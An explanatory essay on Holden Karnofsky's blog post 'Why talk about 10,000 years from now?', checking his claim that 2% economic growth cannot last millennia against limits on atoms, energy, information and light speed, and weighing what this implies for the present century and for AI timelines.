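# Holden Karnofsky's "Why talk about 10,000 years from now?": what it argues and how to test it

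## What the post says and what it answers

*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* is a short essay that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 5 August 2021. It defends a habit that had puzzled some readers: treating centuries and even millennia as short stretches of time and asking what will still matter at the end of them. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of increasingly powerful models, as the AI-policy researchers at GovAI note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

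The blog Cold Takes began in July 2021. Its name refers to Karnofsky's practice of writing most posts at least a month before publishing them. Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021) lists futurism over "the next 10,000+ years" among its themes. The landing page for the blog's main series, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, states the thesis that the twenty-first century could be the most important ever for humanity, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology enough to bring a deeply unfamiliar future far sooner than most people imagine. Karnofsky calls this transformative AI, which *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines as AI powerful enough to bring the world into a "qualitatively different future". The most recent change he cites on that scale is the Industrial Revolution. The series uses "most important" in two senses. In the likelier one, humans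 as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and this century is their last chance to shape how that happens. In the other, whatever replaces them also fixes the values of a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years.

The essay on 10,000 years replies to readers of *This Can't Go On*, which Karnofsky had published two days earlier. *This Can't Go On* argues that the world economy cannot keep growing at its present pace for even another 10,000 years. Unlike the reply, it is part of the series' main argument. Karnofsky left the reply off the list of six supplementary posts in the series roadmap, though it does appear as the last of seven appendices in the collected PDF, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*. In Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* he lists it separately from the series and describes it as a summary of "one of the central attitudes of this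 blog". That description is probably the best guide to reading the essay, which explains an outlook that the case about AI does not depend on.

### The growth claim and the shrug

Economic growth is the rise in an economy's total output from one year to the next, after taking out the rise in prices. Cold Takes' *What is Economic Growth?* has a toy example. Ten islanders produce 20,000 servings of rice and beans in a year, at $10 a serving, which makes $200,000. The next year there are twelve of them, they produce 24,000 servings, and the price has gone up to $15, which makes $360,000. Output in dollars is 1.8 times what it was, but prices are 1.5 times what they were, and 1.8 divided by 1.5 is 1.2. The growth rate is 20%, exactly what a count of the servings would give. (Nobody on the island eats any better than before. Growth in this sense can come from more people as well as from richer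 ones.)

Karnofsky assumes long-run growth of 2% a year, his guess at the pace of the most developed economies. The world as a whole has been growing faster, partly because poorer countries are catching up. He checked the guess against American data, which gave 2.5% a year for 2000 to 2020 and 2.05% for 2015 to 2020. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, because 1.02 raised to the 35th power is almost exactly 2. It is four times its original size after 70 years and about a thousand times after 350. Karnofsky calculates that some 8,200 years of this growth would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy.

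If that is right, the growth people are used to must eventually stop, and Karnofsky describes three ways it could. In *stagnation*, growth fades until the economy reaches its maximum size, and from then on people can only argue over how to divide what there is. In an *explosion*, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, or even every week or hour, and slows only as it nears the limits of what is possible. A technology that could copy human minds or do their work might drive this. In a *collapse*, a global catastrophe sets civilisation back so far that it never returns to today's level of growth, with human extinction as the extreme case. He adds that something else may happen, and he does not think stagnation is the most likely outcome.

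Karnofsky reports that the common reaction was "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" A Hacker News commenter on *This Can't Go On* responded similarly, writing "how about we worry about that in 8100 years?" Another replied that the calculation serves to refute the idea of indefinite growth, and that the real limit will come much sooner. Many others in the thread attacked the calculation itself. The reaction Karnofsky describes is a different objection, and in some ways a harder one, because it accepts the arithmetic and denies only that anyone alive has a reason to care. So he does not defend the arithmetic in his reply. He did that in a separate follow-up three weeks later.

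### The billion-year-old observer

Karnofsky starts by noting that the universe has existed for billions of years and our species, by his reckoning, for millions, and that civilisation could have billions of years ahead of it. With those timescales in mind, he tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would. Such an observer, looking at a chart of economic history, would think that today's growth "just got started", although it started several human lifetimes ago.

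Two months later, in *If I were a billion years old*, Karnofsky put numbers to the idea. He was 40, so he scaled a billion years down to 40. On that scale, humans first used tools about six weeks ago, farming began about four hours ago, and everything since the Industrial Revolution fits into the last few minutes. Karnofsky doesn't apply the scale to the future, but the 10,000 years that the objector wants to wait out would take about three and a half hours. All but a few of the day's events would seem fleeting to a billion-year-old observer. The observer does not look down on ordinary lives, though, and Karnofsky stresses that each of them is hugely important.

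None of this answers the objector yet, because changing the units makes 10,000 years feel short without changing any fact about them. A person with perhaps fifty years left may reasonably ask why an imaginary being's sense of time should matter. Karnofsky gives three reasons for adopting it. The first, which he clearly considers the least important, is that he finds the view refreshing.

### Persons who do not exist yet

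Karnofsky calls effective altruism his "main obsession". It is a movement and way of thinking that tries to find out, through evidence and reasoning, how to do as much good as possible, counting everyone's interests equally. He argues that things matter more when they affect more persons, and that many more persons will live over the coming billions of years than over the next generation or few. He concludes that the long-run future matters more than the near future, at least "in some sense". He writes "persons" rather than "people" to cover every human, animal or other thing whose welfare ought to concern us, possibly including AI. The distant future may well not matter more to him and the people he loves, he says, but it does from a standpoint that gives all persons equal weight.

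Karnofsky acknowledges an obvious gap in this argument. The number of future people, however large, gives us no reason to act unless we can affect them. He imagines the objection that nothing we do will affect all of those people, so we should work on what we can change, which is the next generation or few. He is "not convinced". He thinks this could be the most important century of all time, and that some things we do now could matter for billions of years. His example is reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

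Extinction is a well-chosen example. Answering the retort requires an act that would affect everyone who will ever live. Few acts would, but preventing extinction is one, since if humanity dies out nobody comes after. Karnofsky offers it only as an example, though, and goes no further than "could end up mattering." He does not estimate the size of the risk here, say how far anyone could lower it, or consider whether a danger averted today would be replaced by another in a few centuries.

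Karnofsky then makes a more modest claim. Even if he could not name a single act with effects on that scale, he writes, he would still be very interested in looking for one. He would read the news and ask whether any of it affects which of explosion, stagnation and collapse we end up with, or what kind of digital civilisation we build for the long run, and if none of it does, what would. This is much easier to accept than the previous claim, because a search that will probably fail can still be worth making if the possible benefit is large and the search takes little effort. It also implies much less, since someone could accept all of it and conclude only that a few people should spend some of their time thinking about the matter. The case for searching would also weaken if the search kept finding nothing, and Karnofsky doesn't indicate when he would stop.

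### How odd the present is

Karnofsky's remaining reason, which does not depend on future people, is that we live in a very weird time. Nearly all scientific and technological progress, and nearly all economic growth, has happened within a few hundred years, and he expects those years to still look like an outlier billions of years from now. In *This Can't Go On* he cites, as informal evidence, Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which begins in 4 million BC but has 553 of its 654 pages covering the time after 1500. He concedes that books like that may favour the recent past, but the bias would have to be very strong to account for 85% of the pages.

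Karnofsky describes walking down a street and seeing people calmly driving steel cars at 40 miles an hour, other people calmly working a massive crane on a new skyscraper, and a plane flying over. In billions of years of life on Earth, only the humans of the last hundred years or so have been able to do anything like this, yet everyone is "very humdrum" about it. He finds the scene "crazy and weird and short-lived", and thinks nobody knows where it goes next.

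Karnofsky uses the scene to explain why he thinks people instinctively dismiss wild predictions: they overestimate the stability and hidden wisdom of the way things have been for generations. People who grew up with cars and planes take the present state of the world as normal, but someone who had watched the whole story would see that it is brief and recent. Imagining such an observer may make us more open to strange possibilities, and then perhaps better at noticing which of them might really happen and which our actions might affect.

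Karnofsky qualifies that last step with two "maybes", and more depends on the second. Being open to strange predictions means considering bad ones along with good ones. The imagined observer knows that large changes have happened, which is a sound reason not to reject a forecast merely for sounding strange, but it doesn't help distinguish a sound forecast from a silly one. In the opening piece of the series, reprinted in the collected PDF, Karnofsky writes that the wildness of such claims was probably the biggest single reason he doubted them for many years. His remedy, given in the series summary, is to stay open to strange ideas while examining them as rigorously as possible. The essay on 10,000 years encourages that openness, but the ideas have to be examined elsewhere.

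His two main reasons also appeal to different readers. One depends on valuing persons in the distant future. The other is a factual claim that the present is unstable, which should interest even people who care about nobody beyond their own grandchildren, since an explosion or a collapse could arrive in their grandchildren's lifetimes. This is the more threatening reply to the reader who said "call me in a few thousand years", but Karnofsky does not press it. He closes by saying that 200 years would be the blink of an eye to his imaginary observer, and leaves the argument that the change might come soon to *This Can't Go On*.

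### What the post borrows

*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* relies heavily on other pieces, which Karnofsky links to but does not restate. The growth limit comes from *This Can't Go On*. The enormous number of future persons comes from *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an earlier instalment about minds that run as software and could spread through space. The principle that all persons count equally comes from *Radical Empathy*, an essay he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2017. The suggestion that this may be the most important century rests on the whole series. The essay contains no evidence about AI, and the word appears only once, with a question mark, in the footnote that defines "persons". The essay is therefore the wrong source to cite for a growth calculation or a forecast of transformative AI.

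In the essay itself, Karnofsky argues that a certain point of view is worth trying on, and a reader can agree with that while rejecting nearly everything he sees from it. Whether the view should change anybody's mind about the present depends on three questions that he leaves for elsewhere. Does the growth limit hold, or could an economy keep growing for 10,000 years by drawing ever more value from the same matter? If it does hold, can we infer anything about this century in particular from a limit so far away? And can anything people do now make a difference thousands or billions of years later, in a direction they could have foreseen?

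## Checking whether today's growth could last 10,000 years

Anyone can check the calculation in *This Can't Go On* with logarithms. After 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be 1.02^8200 times its present size. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086. Multiplying that by 8,200 gives about 70.5, and 10^70.5 is roughly 3×10^70.

To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky took the highest figure Wikipedia listed for the mass of the Milky Way, 4.5 trillion Suns, and treated all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. He got 5.4×10^69 atoms and rounded up to 10^70, which works out to about three economies the size of today's per atom. Both choices raise the estimate, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which contains no atoms. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the mass of the galaxy and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion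 Suns, with only 6.5% of that in ordinary matter. Those figures give closer to 10^68 atoms.

Karnofsky adapted the argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who made it in Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth* in September 2009. Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year. Over 10,000 years it would double 667 times and grow by a factor of 10^200. If that economy were shared among 10^70 atoms, each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times better. These figures look far more extreme than Karnofsky's only because Hanson used a faster rate and a longer period. At Hanson's rate, the economy would pass one world economy per atom after about 3,500 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) has a milder version, in which 3,000 years of growth at Hanson's rate would require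 each atom to support one person at today's standard of living.

### How much the inputs matter

If F is the largest factor by which the economy can grow and g is the yearly growth rate, the time until growth hits the limit is

T = ln(F) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives T in years for three limits.

| Limit | F | 1% growth | 2% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
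| One of today's economies per atom in the solar system | 10^57 | 13,200 | 6,600 | 4,450 |
| One per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 16,200 | 8,100 | 5,450 |
| A thousand per atom in the galaxy | 10^73 | 16,900 | 8,500 | 5,700 |

Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time to reach the limit. At 2% growth, making the limit a thousand times higher adds only about 350 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, derive that for energy too, the time to a limit varies inversely with the growth rate but only with the logarithm of the resource's size.

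An error in Karnofsky's follow-up post provides a test of this. He gives the number of seconds in a year as 3×10^8, which is ten times too many, but the mistake moves his date, 9,150 years from now, by only about 120 years.

The result's sensitivity to the growth rate is less favorable to his argument. At anything below about 1.6% a year, the economy gets through 10,000 years without reaching the size of one of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy. His claim therefore applies to today's rate and doesn't show that growth of any kind must end within 10,000 years. At 2%, the claim holds with some margin, because 10,000 years of growth would multiply the economy by 10^86, or ten million billion of today's economies per atom.

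### Atoms, energy or information

The physicist Tom Murphy looked at energy use instead. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, he noted that American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, but he used a rate of 2.3% because it conveniently gives a factor of ten per century. He calculated that at this rate humanity would be using the Sun's entire output after 1,350 years. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so using the output of all of them would take eleven more factors of ten, or 1,100 more years, for a total of about 2,500. In a later article for *Nature Physics*, *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy started from a higher figure for present-day energy use and got 2,400 years.

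Energy runs out much sooner than atoms because the galaxy's starlight is only about 10^24 times the energy humanity uses now, which is 46 factors of ten below Karnofsky's limit. The time growth takes to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of that limit, so an error of a factor of ten or a thousand changes the result little, but counting the wrong resource can change it a lot.

Murphy's limit comes even sooner if all the energy is used on Earth, because nearly all of it ends up as heat. He calculates that at 2.3% growth, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that growth of around 1% would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. These limits on energy use limit the economy only if output cannot keep rising while energy use stays flat. Murphy thinks it cannot,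 for reasons discussed below.

One reader of *This Can't Go On* objected that atoms were the wrong unit because energy can also carry valuable patterns, as a radio broadcast of an opera does without consuming atoms. The reader proposed counting information instead. A physical law called the Bekenstein bound limits how many bits a region of a given size and energy can hold. Readers calculated limits of about 10^75 bits for the Earth and 4×10^106 for the galaxy. If today's economy counts as a single bit and the number of bits grows by 2% a year, the Earth reaches its limit after 8,720 years and the galaxy after 12,395.

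That second figure is later than 10,000 years, which would contradict the claim, but it relies on two unrealistic assumptions. It assumes we could fill the galaxy in 12,395 years, when light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. It also assumes that today's world economy needs only one bit, which is far too little. If today's economy needs 10^20 bits, the galaxy is full after about 10,070 years and the Earth after about 6,400.

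The ceilings are also uncertain. Freeman Dyson found that life in an open universe could process unlimited information with finite energy. After astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that the recoverable information is finite. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) recounts this history and caps the entropy available to any one civilisation at about 3×10^122 units. Sandberg and Manheim, however, allow 10^134 bits for the volume within reach in 100,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with a lower cap on everything a civilisation could ever use. At 2% growth, it would take about 1,300 years to get from the lower limit to the higher one.

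### The speed of light

A growing economy would soon be unable to expand fast enough to use the galaxy, although all the galactic figures so far assume it could. If a sphere's volume grows by 2% a year, its radius grows by about two-thirds of a percent. Once the radius is 150 light-years, that is one light-year per year, so the edge is already moving at the speed of light. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Asimov limit. Beyond it, the economy cannot add stars at 2% a year, however many are left to reach.

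Sandberg and Manheim make a more general argument. The matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, because it lies within a sphere whose radius expands no faster than the speed of light. Something that grows with the cube of time has a yearly growth rate of 3 divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 2% after 150 years of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. They conclude that economic growth must eventually become polynomial, meaning that it follows a fixed power of time instead of compounding.

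This holds only if the value each piece of matter can yield is also limited, and Sandberg and Manheim test several possible limits. Over the 100,000 years they consider, 2% annual growth would multiply the economy by 10^860. Turning the Milky Way into plutonium, at 2007 prices, would give a return of 0.075% a year. If all its mass became people, each producing as much as the whole world does now, the return would be 0.1%. If each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, it would be 0.3%.

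These results are averages over 100,000 years, and growth need not be even. An average return of 0.1% a year over that time gives the same total growth as about 5,000 years at 2% followed by none. The total growth in the 10^100-dollar case equals about 15,000 years at 2%. So the bounds easily rule out 2% growth for 100,000 years, but they rule it out for 10,000 years only if there is some limit to how productive a person can be. The most serious objection denies that there is such a limit.

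### Value that needs no more matter

Bryan Caplan, another economist, made the objection to Hanson at Econlib (2009). "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote. He saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% could not continue forever inside simulations once virtual reality works, with everyone ruling a private utopia.

Hanson replied by asking what a standard of living 10^140 times higher would mean to the person enjoying it. Suppose the wellbeing of someone at subsistence level rises with the square root of income, a fairly ordinary assumption about risk. They can either take today's average income, 20 times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10^140-fold income only if every die comes up 1. The chance of that is 1 in 10^69, but the square root of 10^140 is 10^70, so the gamble has an expected wellbeing of 10, compared with about 4.5 for the sure thing, and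 they should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience open to creatures like us could justify that choice.

Caplan replied at Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual-reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours. In an addition to his own post, Hanson asked whether this person would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. If not, its value to them is finite. This seems right as far as it goes, because Caplan's example shows only that someone could get everything they want, not that they would want it infinitely much.

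Karnofsky took up the same objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, where he first concedes that such an economy is conceivable. Suppose people discover an experience that the market values at 10^85 of today's dollars, about 10^71 times the world's annual output. If one person had it once, the economy would be large enough, using only the 10^28 atoms of a human body. But a risk-neutral person would accept almost certain immediate death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took that gamble, they would probably all die. Karnofsky calls the assumption of risk neutrality "iffy".

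He then tries to make the most generous assumptions possible. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. With the number of seconds corrected, 2% growth would reach this total after about 9,000 years. By year 10,000, each atom would need to have a year worth about 300 million times as much as a perfect year.

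The perfect year also helps with a complaint from several readers that dividing GDP by atoms means very little, since it at least replaces the ratio with something a reader can try to imagine. One reader pointed out that Jeff Bezos's fortune comes to about $3 billion per organ, and that nobody can say at what figure this would become implausible. The complaint is fair, because a ratio of dollars to atoms has no natural ceiling. Karnofsky agreed in reply that his original comparison was an intuition pump and not an airtight argument.

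The argument depends on Karnofsky's definition of growth. He stipulates "2% really real growth", so that each year brings 2% more of whatever is valuable about the world's output. If GDP statistics stop tracking what people care about, the published rate could stay at 2% indefinitely and no physical limit would stop it. He leaves that possibility for another debate, which is reasonable because growth of that kind would not be worth having.

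The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more awkward problem in a comment on Hanson's 2009 post. Physicists conjecture that a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, one of those states must be the most valuable, but we can't infer from this how valuable it is or how fast the maximum grows with the region's size. Ord added that some arrangements of matter might even have infinite value. A reader of Karnofsky's later suggested that the maximum could be very high because a digital mind using a million times more computation might have far more than a million times the welfare.

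Sandberg and Manheim answer the infinite case by arguing that whoever does the valuing is a physical being with finitely many possible states, so the values that can guide its decisions are finite too. This is persuasive if one accepts their physics, but it does little to support the 10,000-year claim. The largest number they think the galaxy could store has about 3×10^133 digits, while 10,000 years of 2% growth needs a number with only 87 digits. They doubt that any sensible idea of value amounts to storing huge numbers. They are surely right, but that is a judgement about value and doesn't follow from physics.

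The 10,000-year limit therefore rests on two premises. The first is that physics limits the matter, energy and information within reach, which nobody in these exchanges gives a good reason to doubt. The second is that no arrangement of matter could be worth millions of billions of today's world economies per atom. This almost certainly holds for human beings, but it is less certain for designed minds, and Hanson allows that one might perhaps create creatures that value matter that highly.

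Karnofsky makes the same allowance, and says he never meant to offer a mathematical proof that 2% growth is impossible. He argues instead that a civilisation that understood value well enough to build such minds would probably rearrange its matter and get close to the maximum in a burst. It would be strange for it to improve by 2% every year for thousands of years. He also asks what reason there is to expect steady growth for so long, when the trend is only a couple of centuries old. These are good reasons to doubt that steady growth will last that long, but they don't set a hard limit on it.

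### Growth without more energy

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025), by a geophysicist and a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, makes the most careful recent case for optimism. It starts from an accounting identity in which the power humanity uses equals population times income per person, divided by output per unit of power. The growth rate of power use is therefore the growth rate of population plus that of income per person, minus that of output per unit of power. From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and output per unit of power by 1.2%, so power use grew by 2.07% a year.

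If power use stays constant and efficiency keeps improving at 1.2% a year, population and income per person can together grow by 1.2% a year. If the population is also stable, income per person could keep growing at about 70% of its historical rate.

Murphy argues that this can't last. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and the best lighting is within a factor of three of its theoretical maximum. If the economy instead grows by adding things that need few resources, such as art or counselling, physical goods must shrink as a share of it. If they start at half the economy, they would fall to 5% after a century of 2.3% annual growth and 0.5% after two centuries. Murphy says food and energy would then be almost free, so one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. This last step is weak, because everyone else would be very rich too and could bid against the buyer.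 Abbot and Malani reply that Murphy applies physical arguments to GDP, which is not a physical quantity. For example, a new pill that prevents dementia would add enormously to GDP and take almost no extra energy.

Abbot and Malani then let the pace of innovation vary. In their model, output depends on labour, power, other capital and overall productivity. More workers produce more ideas, while a parameter called β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. With β at 1.045, which roughly reproduces past growth, waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable in about 300 years. At 1.1 this happens in under 200 years, at 1 it takes more than a thousand, and at 0.9 it never happens. Published estimates of β for different industries run from 0.9 to 7.2, and the median, 2.5, gives less than a century. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that the model cannot forecast a date, since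 changing β by 0.2 moves the result from under 200 years to never. They interpret "never" as at least a thousand years. They conclude that physical limits may lie many hundreds or thousands of years away, but that this is not certain.

This contradicts Murphy's timetable of a few centuries, but not Karnofsky's claim. Abbot and Malani study an economy confined to the Earth, mostly over the next thousand years, and they write that "limits certainly exist". Their growth rate of 1.2% is also well below his 2%. At 1.2%, the economy would take about 13,500 years to reach one of today's economies per atom, so it could grow for 10,000 years without reaching his limit.

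They come closest to disagreeing with him when they write that population is physically limited "in a way that per capita income is not". The limit on population is easy to check, since at 1% growth a year the human population would weigh as much as the Earth in about 3,000 years. The claim that per capita income has no such limit is Caplan's objection again, and their evidence for it covers 55 years. If their efficiency trend continued for 1,000 years, each unit of energy would produce about 150,000 times as much output as it does now, and after 10,000 years about 10^52 times as much.

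## Judging what the growth limit implies for this century

If 2% growth can last no more than about 8,200 years, at most 82 more centuries can have growth as fast as this one's. Karnofsky infers that ours will probably rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. He allows an exception if the economy repeatedly shrinks and recovers, because each collapse would make room for more fast centuries. The arithmetic is sound, because faster centuries would reach the limit sooner, so fewer of them could fit.

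However, the claim that this century ranks in the top 80 is modest, because it would still be true if growth continued undisturbed for another 8,000 years. If growth at this pace were equally likely to end in each of the 82 centuries, the chance for any one century would be about 1.2%.

The calculation doesn't require even odds. Someone could instead reason from how long modern growth has lasted. If it began 200 years ago and today is a random moment in its lifespan, the chance that it ends within another 100 years is one in three. That is 27 times the estimate from even odds, and the number of atoms in the galaxy has no bearing on which estimate is better.

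Sandberg and Manheim come to a similar conclusion about the "hinge of history", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for a period whose choices decide humanity's later course. They argue that compound growth must eventually give way to slower, polynomial growth, and that this change would be a hinge of a sort. But their argument does not place the change near the present. The argument also depends on the assumption that choices made while growth is fast shape civilisation in a way that later choices cannot. They call this plausible but uncertain, since a civilisation whose growth had slowed could still stop, reflect at length and change direction. Something else, such as extinction or the lock-in of a society's values, would have to make the turning point irreversible.

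### Whether growth has been speeding up

Karnofsky's chart of economic history shows growth getting faster over thousands of years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) extrapolates that pattern most literally. Roodman, then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The estimates rise from $1.6 billion, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion. A constant growth rate fits them badly because the economy has tended to double faster as it got bigger. A curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy fits well, and it reaches infinity in 2047.

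Roodman hoped that allowing for chance would soften this result, so he built a model with random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. For paths starting in 2019, the median year of explosion was still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Growth can accelerate because people can invest in technology as well as in workers and machines. In Roodman's illustration, an economy doubles its labour, capital and skills over a generation, which doubles output. It also doubles its technology, which doubles output again. With four times the output, it can invest four times as much, and in the next generation every input triples and output rises ninefold. The standard growth models of the 1950s avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich a society is, which Roodman finds implausible.

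Extrapolations of this kind have gone wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth peaked in 1968. Roodman's model also fits the modern period poorly. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than it predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower. His fitted curve passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies that the world economy would be growing by 8 or 9% a year in 2026. Karnofsky gives about 7% as the top of the modern range.

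Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gets a median date of 2047. He contrasts this with a view he considers reasonable given present conditions, that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He takes the conflict as a hint that the world economy may be less stable than its last two centuries suggest. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date, and more believable. It also doesn't favour an explosion over a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed.

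Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions whether there was a long acceleration to extrapolate. Garfinkel looked for evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little. In the economist Michael Kremer's classic paper on the subject, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump explains the data at least as well as a continuous trend.

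In a long reply beneath the post, a commenter accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. If the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up could disappear. But growth also accelerated after 1500, when the records are better, and the commenter argues that a few separate constant growth rates fit that period very badly. This is probably the best evidence for acceleration, although much of it comes from the Industrial Revolution alone.

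In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers how much of his argument would still hold if Garfinkel were right. History might then consist of separate growth modes, long periods with their own typical growth rates: millions of years of foraging, about 10,000 of farming and about 200 of industry. Robin Hanson extrapolated this pattern in a 2000 paper and concluded that, if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the world economy could move within a century to a doubling time of "two weeks or less". Even in a mode with a doubling time of two years, the economy would double twenty times in forty years, more than in any mode so far.

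Karnofsky calls this a reasonable best guess and admits that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Three modes contain only two transitions, which is very little to extrapolate from. He thinks his conclusions would still hold, with somewhat weaker support, because the economic models in which automated research speeds up growth do not depend on ancient population figures. Both versions of history are also evidence against treating a constant growth rate as normal. That seems right, but it only makes a break in the trend less surprising and doesn't indicate when one would happen.

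Faster growth would bring the limit much closer. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20. These figures assume the economy could use every atom in the galaxy, though nobody could reach them all in that time. If each atom in the solar system could support an economy the size of today's, there would be room for about 190 doublings, or 16 years of growth at one doubling a month. The limit gives no reason to expect explosive growth, but it matters to this century if such growth begins in it, because nearly all the growth that will ever be possible could then be over within a few lifetimes.

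Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson finds that explosive growth (more than 30% a year) and stagnation are both plausible. Over the last 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, but the growth rate of income per person has stayed constant. Davidson attributes this to new ideas getting harder to find. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will incomes. AI that could do the researchers' work would remove this constraint, so whether growth fades or explodes depends largely on whether such AI arrives.

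### The view from the galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues from a much longer timescale. His timeline of the galaxy runs from its lifeless beginning to when our descendants, human or digital, have settled all of it. He allows about 1.4 billion years for this, based on the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, but thinks that is probably far too long. On this timeline, we live at the very start of the short period in which the galaxy fills up.

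He then imagines someone who thinks all this will take much longer, perhaps 500 years to develop the technology, or 100,000 years if civilisations fall and rise many times. On his chart the difference is less than one pixel. The chart covers roughly 15 billion years, so if it were 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel would stand for 10 million years, a hundred times the 100,000-year delay.

The same scale makes the chart useless for picking out this century. A period of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries, and the chart shows all of them at the same point. Karnofsky concedes that the slower timetable lacks "the same urgency for our generation in particular". The timeline supports a claim about an era, and only if the galaxy eventually fills up. He thinks something will more likely than not prevent this, such as a technical obstacle, a lack of interest, self-destruction or another species, but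 he would find it strange to be nearly certain.

A reader of *This Can't Go On* suggested counting people instead of years, since progress needs people to make it. By some estimates, more than a fifth of everyone who has ever lived was born after 1650, so this makes recent centuries look much less unusual. Asimov's chronology devotes 85% of its pages to the period since 1500. That is about 40,000 times as many pages per year as it gives the four million years before, but only about 20 times as many per person born. Counting people makes our time look more unusual compared with the future, though, because if the galaxy fills up, we are among the very first people who will ever live.

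Another reader objected that early extinction would be quite ordinary. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with one in ten coming from AI. That leaves one in fifteen for everything else, which the reader took to mean a disaster about every 1,500 years. Humans might go extinct as other species have, without leaving any machines behind. Karnofsky agreed that this would not be particularly wild, but he finds it wild to be sure that it will happen.

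The reader's figures also create a problem for the 100,000-year timetable. If the risk stayed at one in fifteen per century, humanity would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving 10,000 years and practically none of surviving 100,000. The delay may be invisible on the chart, but humanity would be likely to survive it only if the risk fell substantially. Ord's estimate covers only the next hundred years, so it doesn't show whether the risk would fall.

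### What the AI forecasts add

Only the AI part of Karnofsky's evidence comes with dates. In *AI Timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on several estimates that he and others had discussed in more detail elsewhere.

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
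| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The biological anchors method estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. The semi-informative priors method leaves out how AI works and uses only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort and computing power they have spent, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The survey results depend on wording, since a minority of the researchers were asked slightly different questions and gave much later dates. Karnofsky acknowledges that no established field of experts studies the question, and that no expert consensus supports or contradicts him.

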